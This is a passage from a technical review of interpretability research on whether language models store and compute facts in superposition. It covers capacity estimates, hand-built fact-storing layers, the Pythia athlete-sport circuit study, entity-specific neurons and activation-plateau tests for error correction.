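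A finer test would remove a neuron's response to one phrase and leave its other responses intact. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into directions that each correspond to a small group of tokens, and removing one direction selectively suppressed the matching activations. The method worked less well in the early layer they examined most closely. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, 46% of the directions activated their neuron as described, compared with 71% in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for random directions in the Gemma layer. The method is also designed to find directions that line up with individual tokens, so it might miss the signal attention uses to mark that the previous word was "social".

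## The argument from the number of facts a model knows

"Michael Jordan" is a word pair too, and some interpretability researchers think that names like this settle the question without anyone having to trace a circuit. They argue that language models must compute most of what they memorise in superposition, for three reasons:

1. To recall that Michael Jordan plays basketball, a model has to compute an AND of the two names. "Michael" alone could just as well lead to Michael Phelps, and a model can't keep every fact about every Michael active at once.
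2. The neurons in the MLP layers compute these ANDs.
3. The model knows more facts than it has neurons.

If the premises are true, a model can't give each fact its own neuron, so facts must share neurons. The third premise is probably true, but the first two hold for only some facts. The conclusion also depends on how many functions a layer computes, which can be far fewer than the number of facts.

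### How many facts could fit into GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in total. Several studies of other transformers suggest how many facts a model of this size could hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had six random attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, which together contained 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits per fact. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their shape. Models that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter, and a twentieth as much when seven eighths of the training text was junk. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.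 Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models for much longer on random facts and found 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for their larger data sets.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | 8-bit facts per neuron in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 840 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 420 |
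| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures, mostly junk text | 0.05 | 21 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1,510 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.1 | 880 |

Even the lowest estimate leaves room for 21 facts per neuron. But these figures are capacities, and GPT-2 also uses its weights for grammar and much else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Li chose the questions by difficulty, so this share can't be used to estimate how many facts a model knows in total. A random sample from a fixed list of facts could provide an estimate for that list. If a model knew 5% of a random sample from a list of 10 million facts, after a correction for lucky guesses, it would know about 500,000 facts on the list.

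A large capacity is also weak evidence of how a model arranges its facts. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, which can hold about 380 facts at 2 bits per weight. Any method that uses the weights efficiently will therefore fit hundreds of facts per neuron, whether or not it computes in superposition.

### Facts that don't need an AND in an MLP layer

A model could recall many facts by adding up scores. Suppose each first name and surname adds or subtracts points, and a positive total means basketball while a negative total means athletics. Michael Jordan and Magic Johnson played basketball, and Michael Johnson was a sprinter. Giving "Magic" and "Jordan" +3 each, and "Michael" and "Johnson" −1 each, gets all three right. No scores would work if there were also a sprinter called Magic Jordan. The two players' totals would have to add up to a positive number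 and the two sprinters' totals to a negative one, but both sums contain the same four names and so must be equal. Only facts that cross in this way strictly need an AND, and it is unclear how common they are.

The same goes for combining a name with a question. "Sport" can add points to every sport, and "Michael Jordan" can add points to basketball, Brooklyn and 1963. Basketball gets points from both, so it has the highest score. The AND happens only when the model picks the highest-scoring answer, and no neuron has to compute it.

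Attention layers can also combine tokens non-linearly. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from their models and still measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Models with MLP layers may well tend to store facts in them, but a model can store facts without them.

A third possibility is that the token embeddings hold the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about subjects that each had a single token. The networks learned to store all the answers about a subject in its embedding and to use the MLP layer to select the answer to the question asked. To test this, they froze a trained network, made up new facts and calculated new embeddings to hold them. The frozen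 MLP layer answered many questions about the new facts, so it can't have been storing the old ones.

Embeddings can make the number of facts per neuron very high. In one series of runs, Ravfogel and colleagues kept the MLP layer at 64 neurons, required 95% accuracy, and increased the number of facts to 262,144, or about 4,000 per neuron. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the dimension the network needed grew much faster with the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues fitted 49,920 facts into a model with 76 neurons, but its embeddings held 99% of the parameters.

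But a name of several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", has no embedding of its own. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the packed representation of such a name may form in the middle layers. They trained probes on the last token of each name in five language models, and scored them by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that earlier layers recognise the name and add facts about the person. If so, a model still has to combine the first and last names, but it needs one AND per person instead of one per fact.

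### What counts as one function

Researchers have tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how a model handles 1,500 athletes in three sports. A layer computes 1,500 functions if its output identifies the athlete to later layers, but only three if it passes on just the sport. In the second case, a neuron that fires for ten baseball players contributes to a single function, "plays baseball", even though it takes part in ten ANDs.

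One neuron can compute many such ANDs. A neuron with a weight of 1 from "Michael", a weight of 1 from the surname of every Michael who plays basketball, and a bias of −1 fires for "Michael Jordan" but not for "Michael Phelps" or "Serena Jordan". It computes "Michael" AND (any surname on the list). A layer built this way needs at most one neuron for each combination of first name and sport, however many athletes there are. Each neuron has one meaning, such as "a Michael who plays basketball", so nothing in the layer is in superposition.

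An experiment by Basareh and colleagues shows how much the argument depends on what counts as one function. They trained models on 96 subjects with 96 relations each, which makes 9,216 facts. The smallest model that learned them all had 180 neurons. Its embedding table had only 8,640 numbers, which at 2 bits each could hold little more than a quarter of the information, so the attention and MLP weights probably held most of it. Counting each fact as a function gives 51 functions per neuron, which looks like a good case for superposition. But every answer was one of the same 96 entities, so counting "the answer is entity 17" as one function gives only 96 functions, about half the number of neurons.

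The counting argument should count the results that later layers can use separately. If a layer of 3,072 neurons gives later layers a separate result identifying each of 10,000 people, it can't have a dedicated neuron for each person, and the argument works.

### Two neurons for any number of names

The researchers who trained the six-neuron network for famous names also built one by hand that needs only two neurons. Each first name gets a score, and the matching surname gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the scores in a famous name total zero. For example, "Michael" has 1 and "Jordan" −1, while "Serena" has 2 and "Williams" −2. One neuron computes ReLU(total) and the other ReLU(−total). If either neuron is active, the name is not famous.

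| Name | Total | First neuron | Second neuron | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Tiger Woods | 0 | 0 | 0 | famous |
| Tiger Jordan | 2 | 2 | 0 | not famous |
| Serena Woods | −1 | 0 | 1 | not famous |

Memorising another famous name takes a new score but no new neuron, so two neurons can memorise a thousand names. They still compute only one function, whether a name is famous, so there are fewer functions than neurons and no superposition.

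The method has trouble with names that overlap. To accept Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson, the network has to give "Magic" the same score as "Michael", so it also accepts "Magic Jordan".

It is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 1,000, and the network rejects a name if either neuron outputs more than one half. If the signal for "Tiger" is 1% too strong and the signal for "Woods" is 1% too weak, the total is off by 2% of the score. This error is harmless for a score of 3 but reaches the threshold for scores of 25 and above. At this noise level, the network can handle about 50 names if it also uses zero and negative scores. Reading the names from the residual stream adds another limit, because a pair cancels only if the neuron's input weights are perpendicular to the sum of the two names' directions. In 768 dimensions, the weights can meet at most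 767 independent conditions of this kind, unless training has shaped the embeddings to carry the scores.

More neurons would solve the noise problem. We could replace each first name's score with a random list of forty +1s and −1s, give the matching surname the opposite list, and use two neurons for each position. The total activity is then 0 for a correct pair and about 40 for a typical wrong pair. With 1,000 famous names, there is about a 95% chance that every wrong pair has a total of at least 10. Errors of 5% in the strength of each name add at most 4 to the total of a correct pair. Eighty neurons can recognise 1,000 names fairly robustly while still computing only one function.

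The more serious limitation is that no neuron activates for any famous name. The layer's output is the same for Michael Jordan and Tiger Woods, so later layers can't use it to determine which sport each man plays. The network shows that recognising more names than there are neurons doesn't require superposition, but it can't recall facts about the people named.

### Layers built to store facts

Other constructions do return answers. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply the output of the non-linear function by a second weighted sum of the input. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) shows that 100 gated neurons can return any chosen number for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 different tokens. The first token switches on its own neuron, whose second set of weights contains the chosen number for each possible second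 token. Each neuron therefore stores 99 facts, none of which uses any other neuron.

Their general design gives every answer a short code. The code length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A separate group of neurons computes each number in the code, and a linear map turns the code into the answer. Ignoring constants, 100,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers would need about 1,300 neurons in a 768-dimensional stream, whereas a simpler design with one neuron per fact would need 100,000.

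It is debatable whether this design computes in superposition. The code has fewer numbers than the layer has neurons, and each neuron works on only one of those numbers. One could therefore say that the layer computes the code in dedicated neurons and only stores the answers in superposition. But if we count each possible answer as a function, and there are more possible answers than neurons, the layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

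Associative memories spread facts more widely. The simplest kind is a single matrix, which stores a fact by adding the outer product of the answer's vector and the vector of the key, which the model uses to look up the answer. Looking up a key gives its own answer plus a little of every other answer whose key overlaps with it. If the keys and answers have random directions in 768 dimensions, a rough calculation suggests that about 9,000 facts fit before this interference starts to produce wrong answers. The matrix has no neurons, so a layer can return more answers than there are dimensions without any non-linear computation, as long as an earlier layer has given each person a distinct key.

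If a key is just the sum of a first name and a last name, the keys for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Phelps" have an overlap of 0.5. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds gated neurons with random input weights, which approximately square the overlap, reducing it to 0.25. Every neuron contributes to every fact, much as in the dense circuit that networks learned for pairwise ANDs. This is computation in superposition if each fact has its own answer and there are more facts than neurons.

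Garcia and colleagues also trained MLP layers with between 16 and 256 neurons on 2,048 facts, using frozen random embeddings that could not hold the answers. Wide enough layers stored every fact. But a transformer could use the facts reliably only if the correct answers scored clearly higher than the alternatives, because its attention layer delivered slightly inaccurate keys. Counting every fact that a layer can store on its own, however small the margin, may therefore overstate how many the whole model can use.

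The researchers also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a kind of associative memory for the examples it stores. Calling a layer an associative memory is therefore a poor argument for superposition, since the description also fits a layer of dedicated neurons. The constructions also don't fully explain how trained layers store facts. The best one by Garcia and colleagues needs six to ten times as many parameters as a trained layer to store the same facts.

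### Editing one fact disturbs others

If facts share neurons, changing one should disturb others. Common editing methods change the output weights of an MLP layer so that the pattern of neuron activity for one fact produces a new answer. In the simplest version, if the activity patterns for two facts have a cosine similarity of 0.03, about 3% of a change to one also applies to the other. As with edits to a single AND, these side effects add up, and 1,000 unrelated edits would disturb a fact almost as much as an intended change.

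*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derived mathematically that a long series of edits interferes with both the original facts and earlier edits, and that the amount of interference depends on how much the stored facts overlap. It found such overlap in all the language models it examined, and concluded that the overlap is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail.

Garcia and colleagues compared editing methods on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote which books. After they changed 10% of the facts, the best existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550 on a scale where 1 means all the edits worked and nothing else changed. Replacing the whole MLP layer with one trained on the revised list scored 0.999. Training on all the facts together lets the layer compensate for interference between them more easily than a series of separate edits can.

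This is more direct evidence of sharing than a capacity estimate, because overlapping activity patterns mean that some of the same neurons are active for both facts. But, as with the "social security" neurons, each shared neuron could have a single meaning, such as "athlete" or "American". The evidence would be stronger if an edit disturbed facts unrelated to the edited one, and if we could predict which facts it disturbed from the neurons they share with it. Even then, the interference would come from the way the layer reads out its neurons, and dedicated neurons in an earlier layer might have combined the names.

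### The count that is missing

The argument shows that if a layer produces more separately usable results than it has neurons, and its input did not already contain them, some neurons must contribute to more than one result. Large models recognize so many people and phrases that this is quite likely, but measuring bits per parameter can't confirm it.

To complete the argument, researchers would need to estimate how many of these results a single layer computes. They could draw 1,000 names at random from a list of 200,000 and run two tests on each. First, a readout of the layer's output, but not of its input, should accurately separate the full name from mixed-up names that use the same words. Second, changing only that result should change the model's later output about the person. If 100 names passed both tests, the layer would compute such a result for about 20,000 people on the list, far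 too many for 3,072 dedicated neurons. If the layer passed on only a few hundred attributes, such as sports and nationalities, it might not need superposition, however many facts the model stores.

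## An attempt to trace how a model looks up athletes' sports

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to trace directly how the MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B get from the name "Michael Jordan" to basketball. They expected this task to involve superposition for much the same reasons as in the counting argument. After six to seven person-months of work, they concluded that they had not understood the mechanism, but their experiments do rule out some simple accounts of it.

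### Reducing the model to five layers

The Google DeepMind team used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by an example about golf. The 1,500 athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football. The team drew them from a larger list, keeping only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter may have let in some lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among the three sports would be right for about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes.

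They then simplified one part of the model at a time and checked how often it still gave the correct sport.

1. *Reading out the sport.* An attention head in layer 16 copies the sport from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the rest of the model with a linear readout built from this head's weights, accuracy was still 98%. The same readout was already about 90% accurate after layer 6.
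2. *Looking up the sport.* They removed the text before the name and replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Accuracy after layer 6 was then 85%, and including more MLP layers brought it up to 94%.
3. *Combining the names.* For names of two tokens, a plain sum could stand in for the first two layers, with one fixed vector for the first name and another for the surname.

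The small network that remains takes the sum of two vectors, passes it through MLP layers 2 to 6 and reads out the sport. It is right for 86% of the athletes in a filtered data set. The readout comes from the weights of a head that the model itself uses, so its success is better evidence that the model uses this information than a fitted probe's success would be.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found support for this choice of layers in three larger models. They located the layers where a probe's accuracy for the sport rises quickly, and trained only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would name a different sport for selected athletes. These edits held up better than edits to other parts of the model when the researchers tested it with multiple-choice questions or retrained it on some of the original facts. The result concerns whole layers, so it doesn't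 show which neurons look up the sport.

### Two proposed mechanisms

The five layers receive only a sum of the two names, so crossed names cause the same problem as crossed word pairs do for a single neuron. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but no linear readout of the sum can accept both of them and reject both Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, which contain the same four names. The layers therefore need a non-linear step, and the researchers considered two ways the layers might perform it.

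The researchers' first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that many neurons each perform an AND directly on the two names. One neuron might fire for "Michael or Tim" followed by "Jordan or Duncan", though it would also fire by mistake for Tim Jordan. Its output would have to boost the facts about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan at once. But each player would have many such neurons, and each neuron would serve a different set of players, so the correct facts would add up while the others largely canceled out. This is similar to the codeword schemes in the theory and to the neurons that together detect "social security".

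Under the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, the early layers turn the sum into a new pattern that is nearly perpendicular to the pattern for any other name, even one with the same surname. Later neurons recognise whole groups of these patterns. For instance, a "plays basketball" neuron could use the sum of all basketball players' patterns as its input weights. This method would fail on the original sums because of the crossed names. Hashing does not depend on who is famous, and even a layer with random weights should do it reasonably well.

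The two hypotheses differ in where superposition occurs. With single-step detokenization, the neurons that recall the facts are shared between people. With hash and lookup, shared neurons may be needed only to tell the names apart, and each fact could then have a dedicated neuron. The researchers deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form and did not expect either to be exactly right.

### Tests of single-step detokenization

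If every neuron works directly from the names, the five layers should not depend on one another. The Google DeepMind team tested this by replacing the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, while leaving intact the signals to the heads that read out the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the signals from layer 2. However, they point out that layer 2 might do something as simple as doubling the surname vector. Later layers would then rely on the doubling, so removing it would harm them even if they performed each AND in a single step.

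The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact the model has stored about a person. The team collected nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his draft year, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. They replaced the output of each neuron in the five layers with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the change in the log probability of each correct answer. For almost every pair of facts, the two sets of effects were barely correlated. The one moderate correlation was between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

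The low correlations rule out a group of neurons that all raise every fact about Jordan by similar amounts. They are weaker evidence against a group whose effects vary between facts. If a neuron is used for a hundred people, its effect on one of Jordan's facts depends heavily on what the other 99 have in common with him, which differs from fact to fact. The correlations could therefore be low even if the neurons all detect the same name. The researchers also note that other neurons may compensate when one is missing.

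Their most elaborate test asks whether the neurons that write the sport also compute the AND. It uses a measure called the non-linear excess, where E is a neuron's average activation:

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other Jordans) − E(other Michaels) + E(neither name)

The excess is 0 for any weighted sum of the two names, 1 for an AND and −1 for an OR. Comparing its value before and after the neuron's non-linear function shows whether the neuron creates an AND or passes on one that it received. (Pythia uses GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU.) With ReLU, the two cases look like this:

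| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither name | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the AND, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Creates the AND, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on an AND, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes on an AND, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames to calculate the averages. For each athlete, they multiplied the excess that each neuron created by the neuron's direct effect on the head that reads out the sport, added up the results, and divided the total by the excess in the readout. Under strict single-step detokenization, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%.

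Most of the AND signal therefore reaches the readout through neurons that received it from earlier ones. The AND itself may still be computed in one step. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 creates the AND and adds 1 to the readout, and a neuron in layer 5 only amplifies this signal and adds another 3. The layer 3 neuron directly contributes 1 of the total excess of 4, so the ratio is 25%. The researchers acknowledge that such amplification lowers the ratio. They also made many subjective choices in designing the test, but report that the result was robust to them.

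### Tests of hash and lookup

The model's MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure hashing would treat the two alike. The difference appeared even in layer 1, which plays no part in the reduced network.

Pure hashing would also leave the sport undetectable until the lookup begins. To check this, the team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. Even on the summed vectors, the probes were right about half the time, compared with a third by chance, probably because some names are distinctive enough to indicate the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5.

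The main evidence for hashing comes from the crossed names. If a layer were linear, the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between these midpoints and divided it by the distance they got with unrelated unknown names in place of the crossed ones. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserves the additive structure of the names, and 1 means the layer destroys that structure completely.

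Most of the MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. With their weights shuffled, they scored only between 0.2 and 0.4, so training made the layers break up the sum more than random layers do. The residual stream still contains the original sum, so it scored lower, rising from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

Neurons that perform ANDs directly on the names would also break up the sum, so this result doesn't favour either hypothesis. But the scores hardly changed when the team started from pairs of unknown names. The layers separate a name from its parts even when there is no fact to recall, which fits a general hash somewhat better than a set of detectors for famous people.

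It remains possible that the early layers mostly hash the names but also add some information about the sport. The researchers found this weaker version of the hypothesis extremely hard to test because it is consistent with almost any gradual improvement across the layers.

### The baseball neuron

A lookup stage might contain neurons that respond to everyone who plays a certain sport. The team found one such neuron for baseball, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5). Its ROC AUC is 89.3%, which means it is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. It raises the score for baseball through the head in layer 16 and lowers the score for football.

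Replacing the neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability it gave the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a large effect for a single neuron, but the model still usually gets the answer right without it, so other neurons must carry much of the information too.

It is unclear how much looking up this neuron does. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present. When the team removed three directions from the neuron's input, that of its output weights and two others linked to the baseball readout, its ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron must therefore also use other information, but this could be an earlier baseball signal in a different direction.

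To test whether the neuron recognises individual players, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest with a ROC AUC of about 60%, where chance is 50%. This could mean that it used information unique to each player, as the researchers first thought, but they later realised that noise in the vectors could also explain the result. Because of this noise, even 1,500 vectors may not capture the shared baseball direction exactly, so some of it can remain after the removal.

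In news articles, the neuron was active in contexts about baseball and sometimes cricket, but on Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A commenter suggested that firing on "goal" may make sense for a neuron that lowers the score for American football, since goals suggest soccer. The neuron is still a poor example of computation in superposition, because it is a strong detector on its own for one of only three answers.

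### An unreadable circuit or the wrong hypotheses

Nanda and colleagues suspect the mechanism may be fundamentally uninterpretable. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone remember that George Brett plays baseball, so a network that memorises such facts has no general rule to learn and does not need to form meaningful intermediate steps. The researchers also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and these networks were no easier to interpret, even though they had all the data.

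Nanda and his colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table from names to vectors, and studying how later layers use those vectors. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative and favoured other approaches, such as transcoders. He still considered the study one of the most trustworthy on factual recall.

On this reading, the neurons might well compute in superposition without having parts a person could understand. The randomly wired layer shows this is possible, since no neuron in it has a meaningful set of inputs. But an arbitrary code can still have a simple explanation. Dugan and colleagues build fact-storing layers with meaningless codes, and the construction method explains exactly how the layers work. The 50-neuron network trained under the fourth-power loss also has arbitrary codewords, and a list of the codewords plus three numbers reproduces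 most of its performance. A lack of meaningful neurons therefore doesn't fully explain why nobody has found a similar description of the athlete circuit.

Alternatively, the team may have tested the wrong hypotheses. They tested only two, which Nanda says came largely from personal intuition. They refuted only the strong versions, so, for example, some neurons might still compute ANDs directly from the names while later neurons amplify the results. This would explain the dependence between layers, the ratio of 23% and the gradual rise in probe accuracy. The low correlations between Jordan's facts are harder to explain this way, unless interference from other people's facts hides the shared effect.

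Running the same tests on a layer whose mechanism is known would help decide between these readings. Garcia and colleagues have built fact-storing layers that work inside transformers, so one could check what the correlations and the non-linear excess look like when shared neurons are known to store the facts. A forum commenter proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport, with as few changes to the weights as possible, and then checking which neurons had changed. Nanda replied that such training might leave the old fact in place and add a new one that cancels it, so the changed neurons need not be the ones that stored the original fact.

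Neither reading establishes superposition, because the task is too small. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons between them, or 33 for each of the 1,500 athletes. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, though they expect Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in total. The experiments show that the five layers together compute the sport and that a later attention head uses it. They don't show that the layers compute more functions than they have neurons, or that the neurons involved in identifying athletes also help look up unrelated facts.

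### Neurons for individual people and places

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found a much simpler pattern in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, the researchers searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. For 99% of the names, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings, acronyms and translations of the name.

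Yona and colleagues then reversed the neuron's output by multiplying it by a negative number. Doing this to the neuron for Barack Obama lowered the score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By a similar standard, 131 of the 200 neurons specifically affected recall about their own entity.

In another experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average activations of many entities, and switched on one neuron. They used 109 questions the model could answer when the name was present. When the neuron belonged to the entity originally named, a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when it belonged to another entity.

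These results suggest that some famous names have dedicated neurons. Pythia 2.8B doesn't seem to have one for Michael Jordan, since a neuron with a large effect on all nine of his facts should have produced high correlations between them. The models may differ, since Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects outside Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

There are also reasons to doubt that each neuron is fully dedicated to its entity. The experiments compared each neuron's effect on its own entity with its effect on other entities, but did not establish what else the neuron responds to in ordinary text. In the published list, "Japan" shares its neuron with "Empire of Japan", and "Troy" with "Helen of Troy", so some neurons may detect a word rather than an entity. Reversing a neuron's output is also a stronger intervention than switching it off. The researchers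 chose the strength of the injected signal separately for each entity, which may have made the success rate higher than a fixed strength would.

The search could also miss shared neurons. It ranks neurons one at a time, so it might miss a name that twenty weakly active neurons detect together. It covered only popular entities, so it provides little evidence about rarer names, which are more likely to depend on shared neurons.

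### Small circuits and backup routes

Some factual circuits can be partly understood neuron by neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer from its activation and a linear approximation of the later layers. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

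Superposition also predicts that a single prompt will use few neurons, so the small number found here doesn't count against it. In the randomly wired layer, each phrase uses only about 10 of the 1,000 neurons. The test is whether the same neurons do other work on other prompts, and some of the descriptions suggest that they might. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". Arora and colleagues also did not examine how neurons combine the two parts of a name, the step that would need an AND.

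Backup routes may make such circuits harder to trace. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name for a model to recall a given fact. To test whether a model needed a certain layer to recall Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they gave that layer activations from a prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Recalling a fact took an average of 5.9 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the token embeddings as a layer. This agrees with the finding that Pythia's layers build on one another.

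For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. These alternatives were longer and usually ended deeper in the model, and it is unclear whether the model uses them when there is no intervention. If it can use them as backups, switching off one neuron at a time may understate how much each neuron normally contributes. This could be another reason for the low correlations between the nine facts about Jordan.

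## Testing language models for error correction

Researchers can test for computation in superposition without tracing a function through individual neurons, by looking for the error correction that a model would need to compute this way over many layers. Such a model should suppress small disturbances but let through changes along feature directions, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call feature-specific error correction. They consider the results of their June 2026 test of six models the first empirical evidence of it outside toy models. The effect is small but consistent, and it could have causes other than computation in superposition.

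### Activation plateaus

The test builds on an experiment with GPT-2 small by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. They ran the remaining layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about two thirds of its length. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

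Error correction would explain the plateau. Suppose about 100 of 20,000 features are active in a real activation. A random push changes most of the 20,000 slightly, and later layers can remove these changes if each one stays below some threshold. A push along a single feature concentrates the change in that feature, so a smaller push should be enough to cross the threshold.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They moved the last token's activation gradually from its value in one text to its value in another. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed close to that of the first text, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second, forming two plateaus. The jump was sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Holding the outputs of all attention layers constant along the path made little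 difference, but holding the outputs of the MLP layers constant removed the plateaus completely. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

The plateaus therefore come from the MLP layers, where the theory places error correction. But a model also applies most of its thresholds in these layers, whatever the thresholds are for.

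Plateaus are also a product of training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models responded almost linearly, and the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. The plateaus therefore pass a random-weight control, unlike many probing results, which also appear in models with random weights.

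The flat regions seem to correspond to meaning. In a small Qwen2 model, the path from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same text with "in" in place of "very" had two flat regions with a jump between them. The path from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" was close to a straight line, probably because both ends lie in the same region.

### Early tests of feature directions

Heimersheim and Mendel tested whether the model treats feature directions differently from random ones, which a plateau around real activations doesn't show. They pushed one real activation towards another, since the difference between the two should consist of a limited number of features. These pushes changed the output sooner than random ones did.

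The result depends heavily on what counts as a random direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and directions chosen without accounting for this have unusually little effect. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and some earlier findings about the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) no longer looked abnormal against it. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report that baseline effects might largely explain its result on directions too.

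*Finding features in Transformers* (March 2026), a preliminary report from the same line of work, used better candidates for features, called contrastive directions. A contrastive direction is the average difference between the activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In three models, activations pushed along contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than activations pushed along differences between random texts. Pushes along contrastive directions also changed what the model wrote. In a Qwen3 model, turning activations for English text about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the internal response peaked at a similar angle.

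However, a model might be sensitive to the difference between English and Mandarin only because the language affects almost every later prediction. Showing that the model is especially sensitive to this direction requires comparing the direction with nearby ones that should have similar effects.

### Pure directions and mixtures

The June paper therefore compares each pair of candidate directions with mixtures of the two. The procedure has five steps.

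1. Choose two directions that are already almost perpendicular, and adjust them so that they are exactly perpendicular to each other and to the activation.
2. Take the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of a short text, and rotate it towards one of the directions in small steps. At each step, run the later layers and measure how far the residual stream near the end of the model has moved from its normal value. Use the median over 30 texts.
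3. Find the angle at which this movement crosses a threshold. The threshold is half of the maximum response along the less responsive of the two directions.
4. Repeat this for the other direction and for mixtures of the two in different proportions.
5. Fit a curve to the results.

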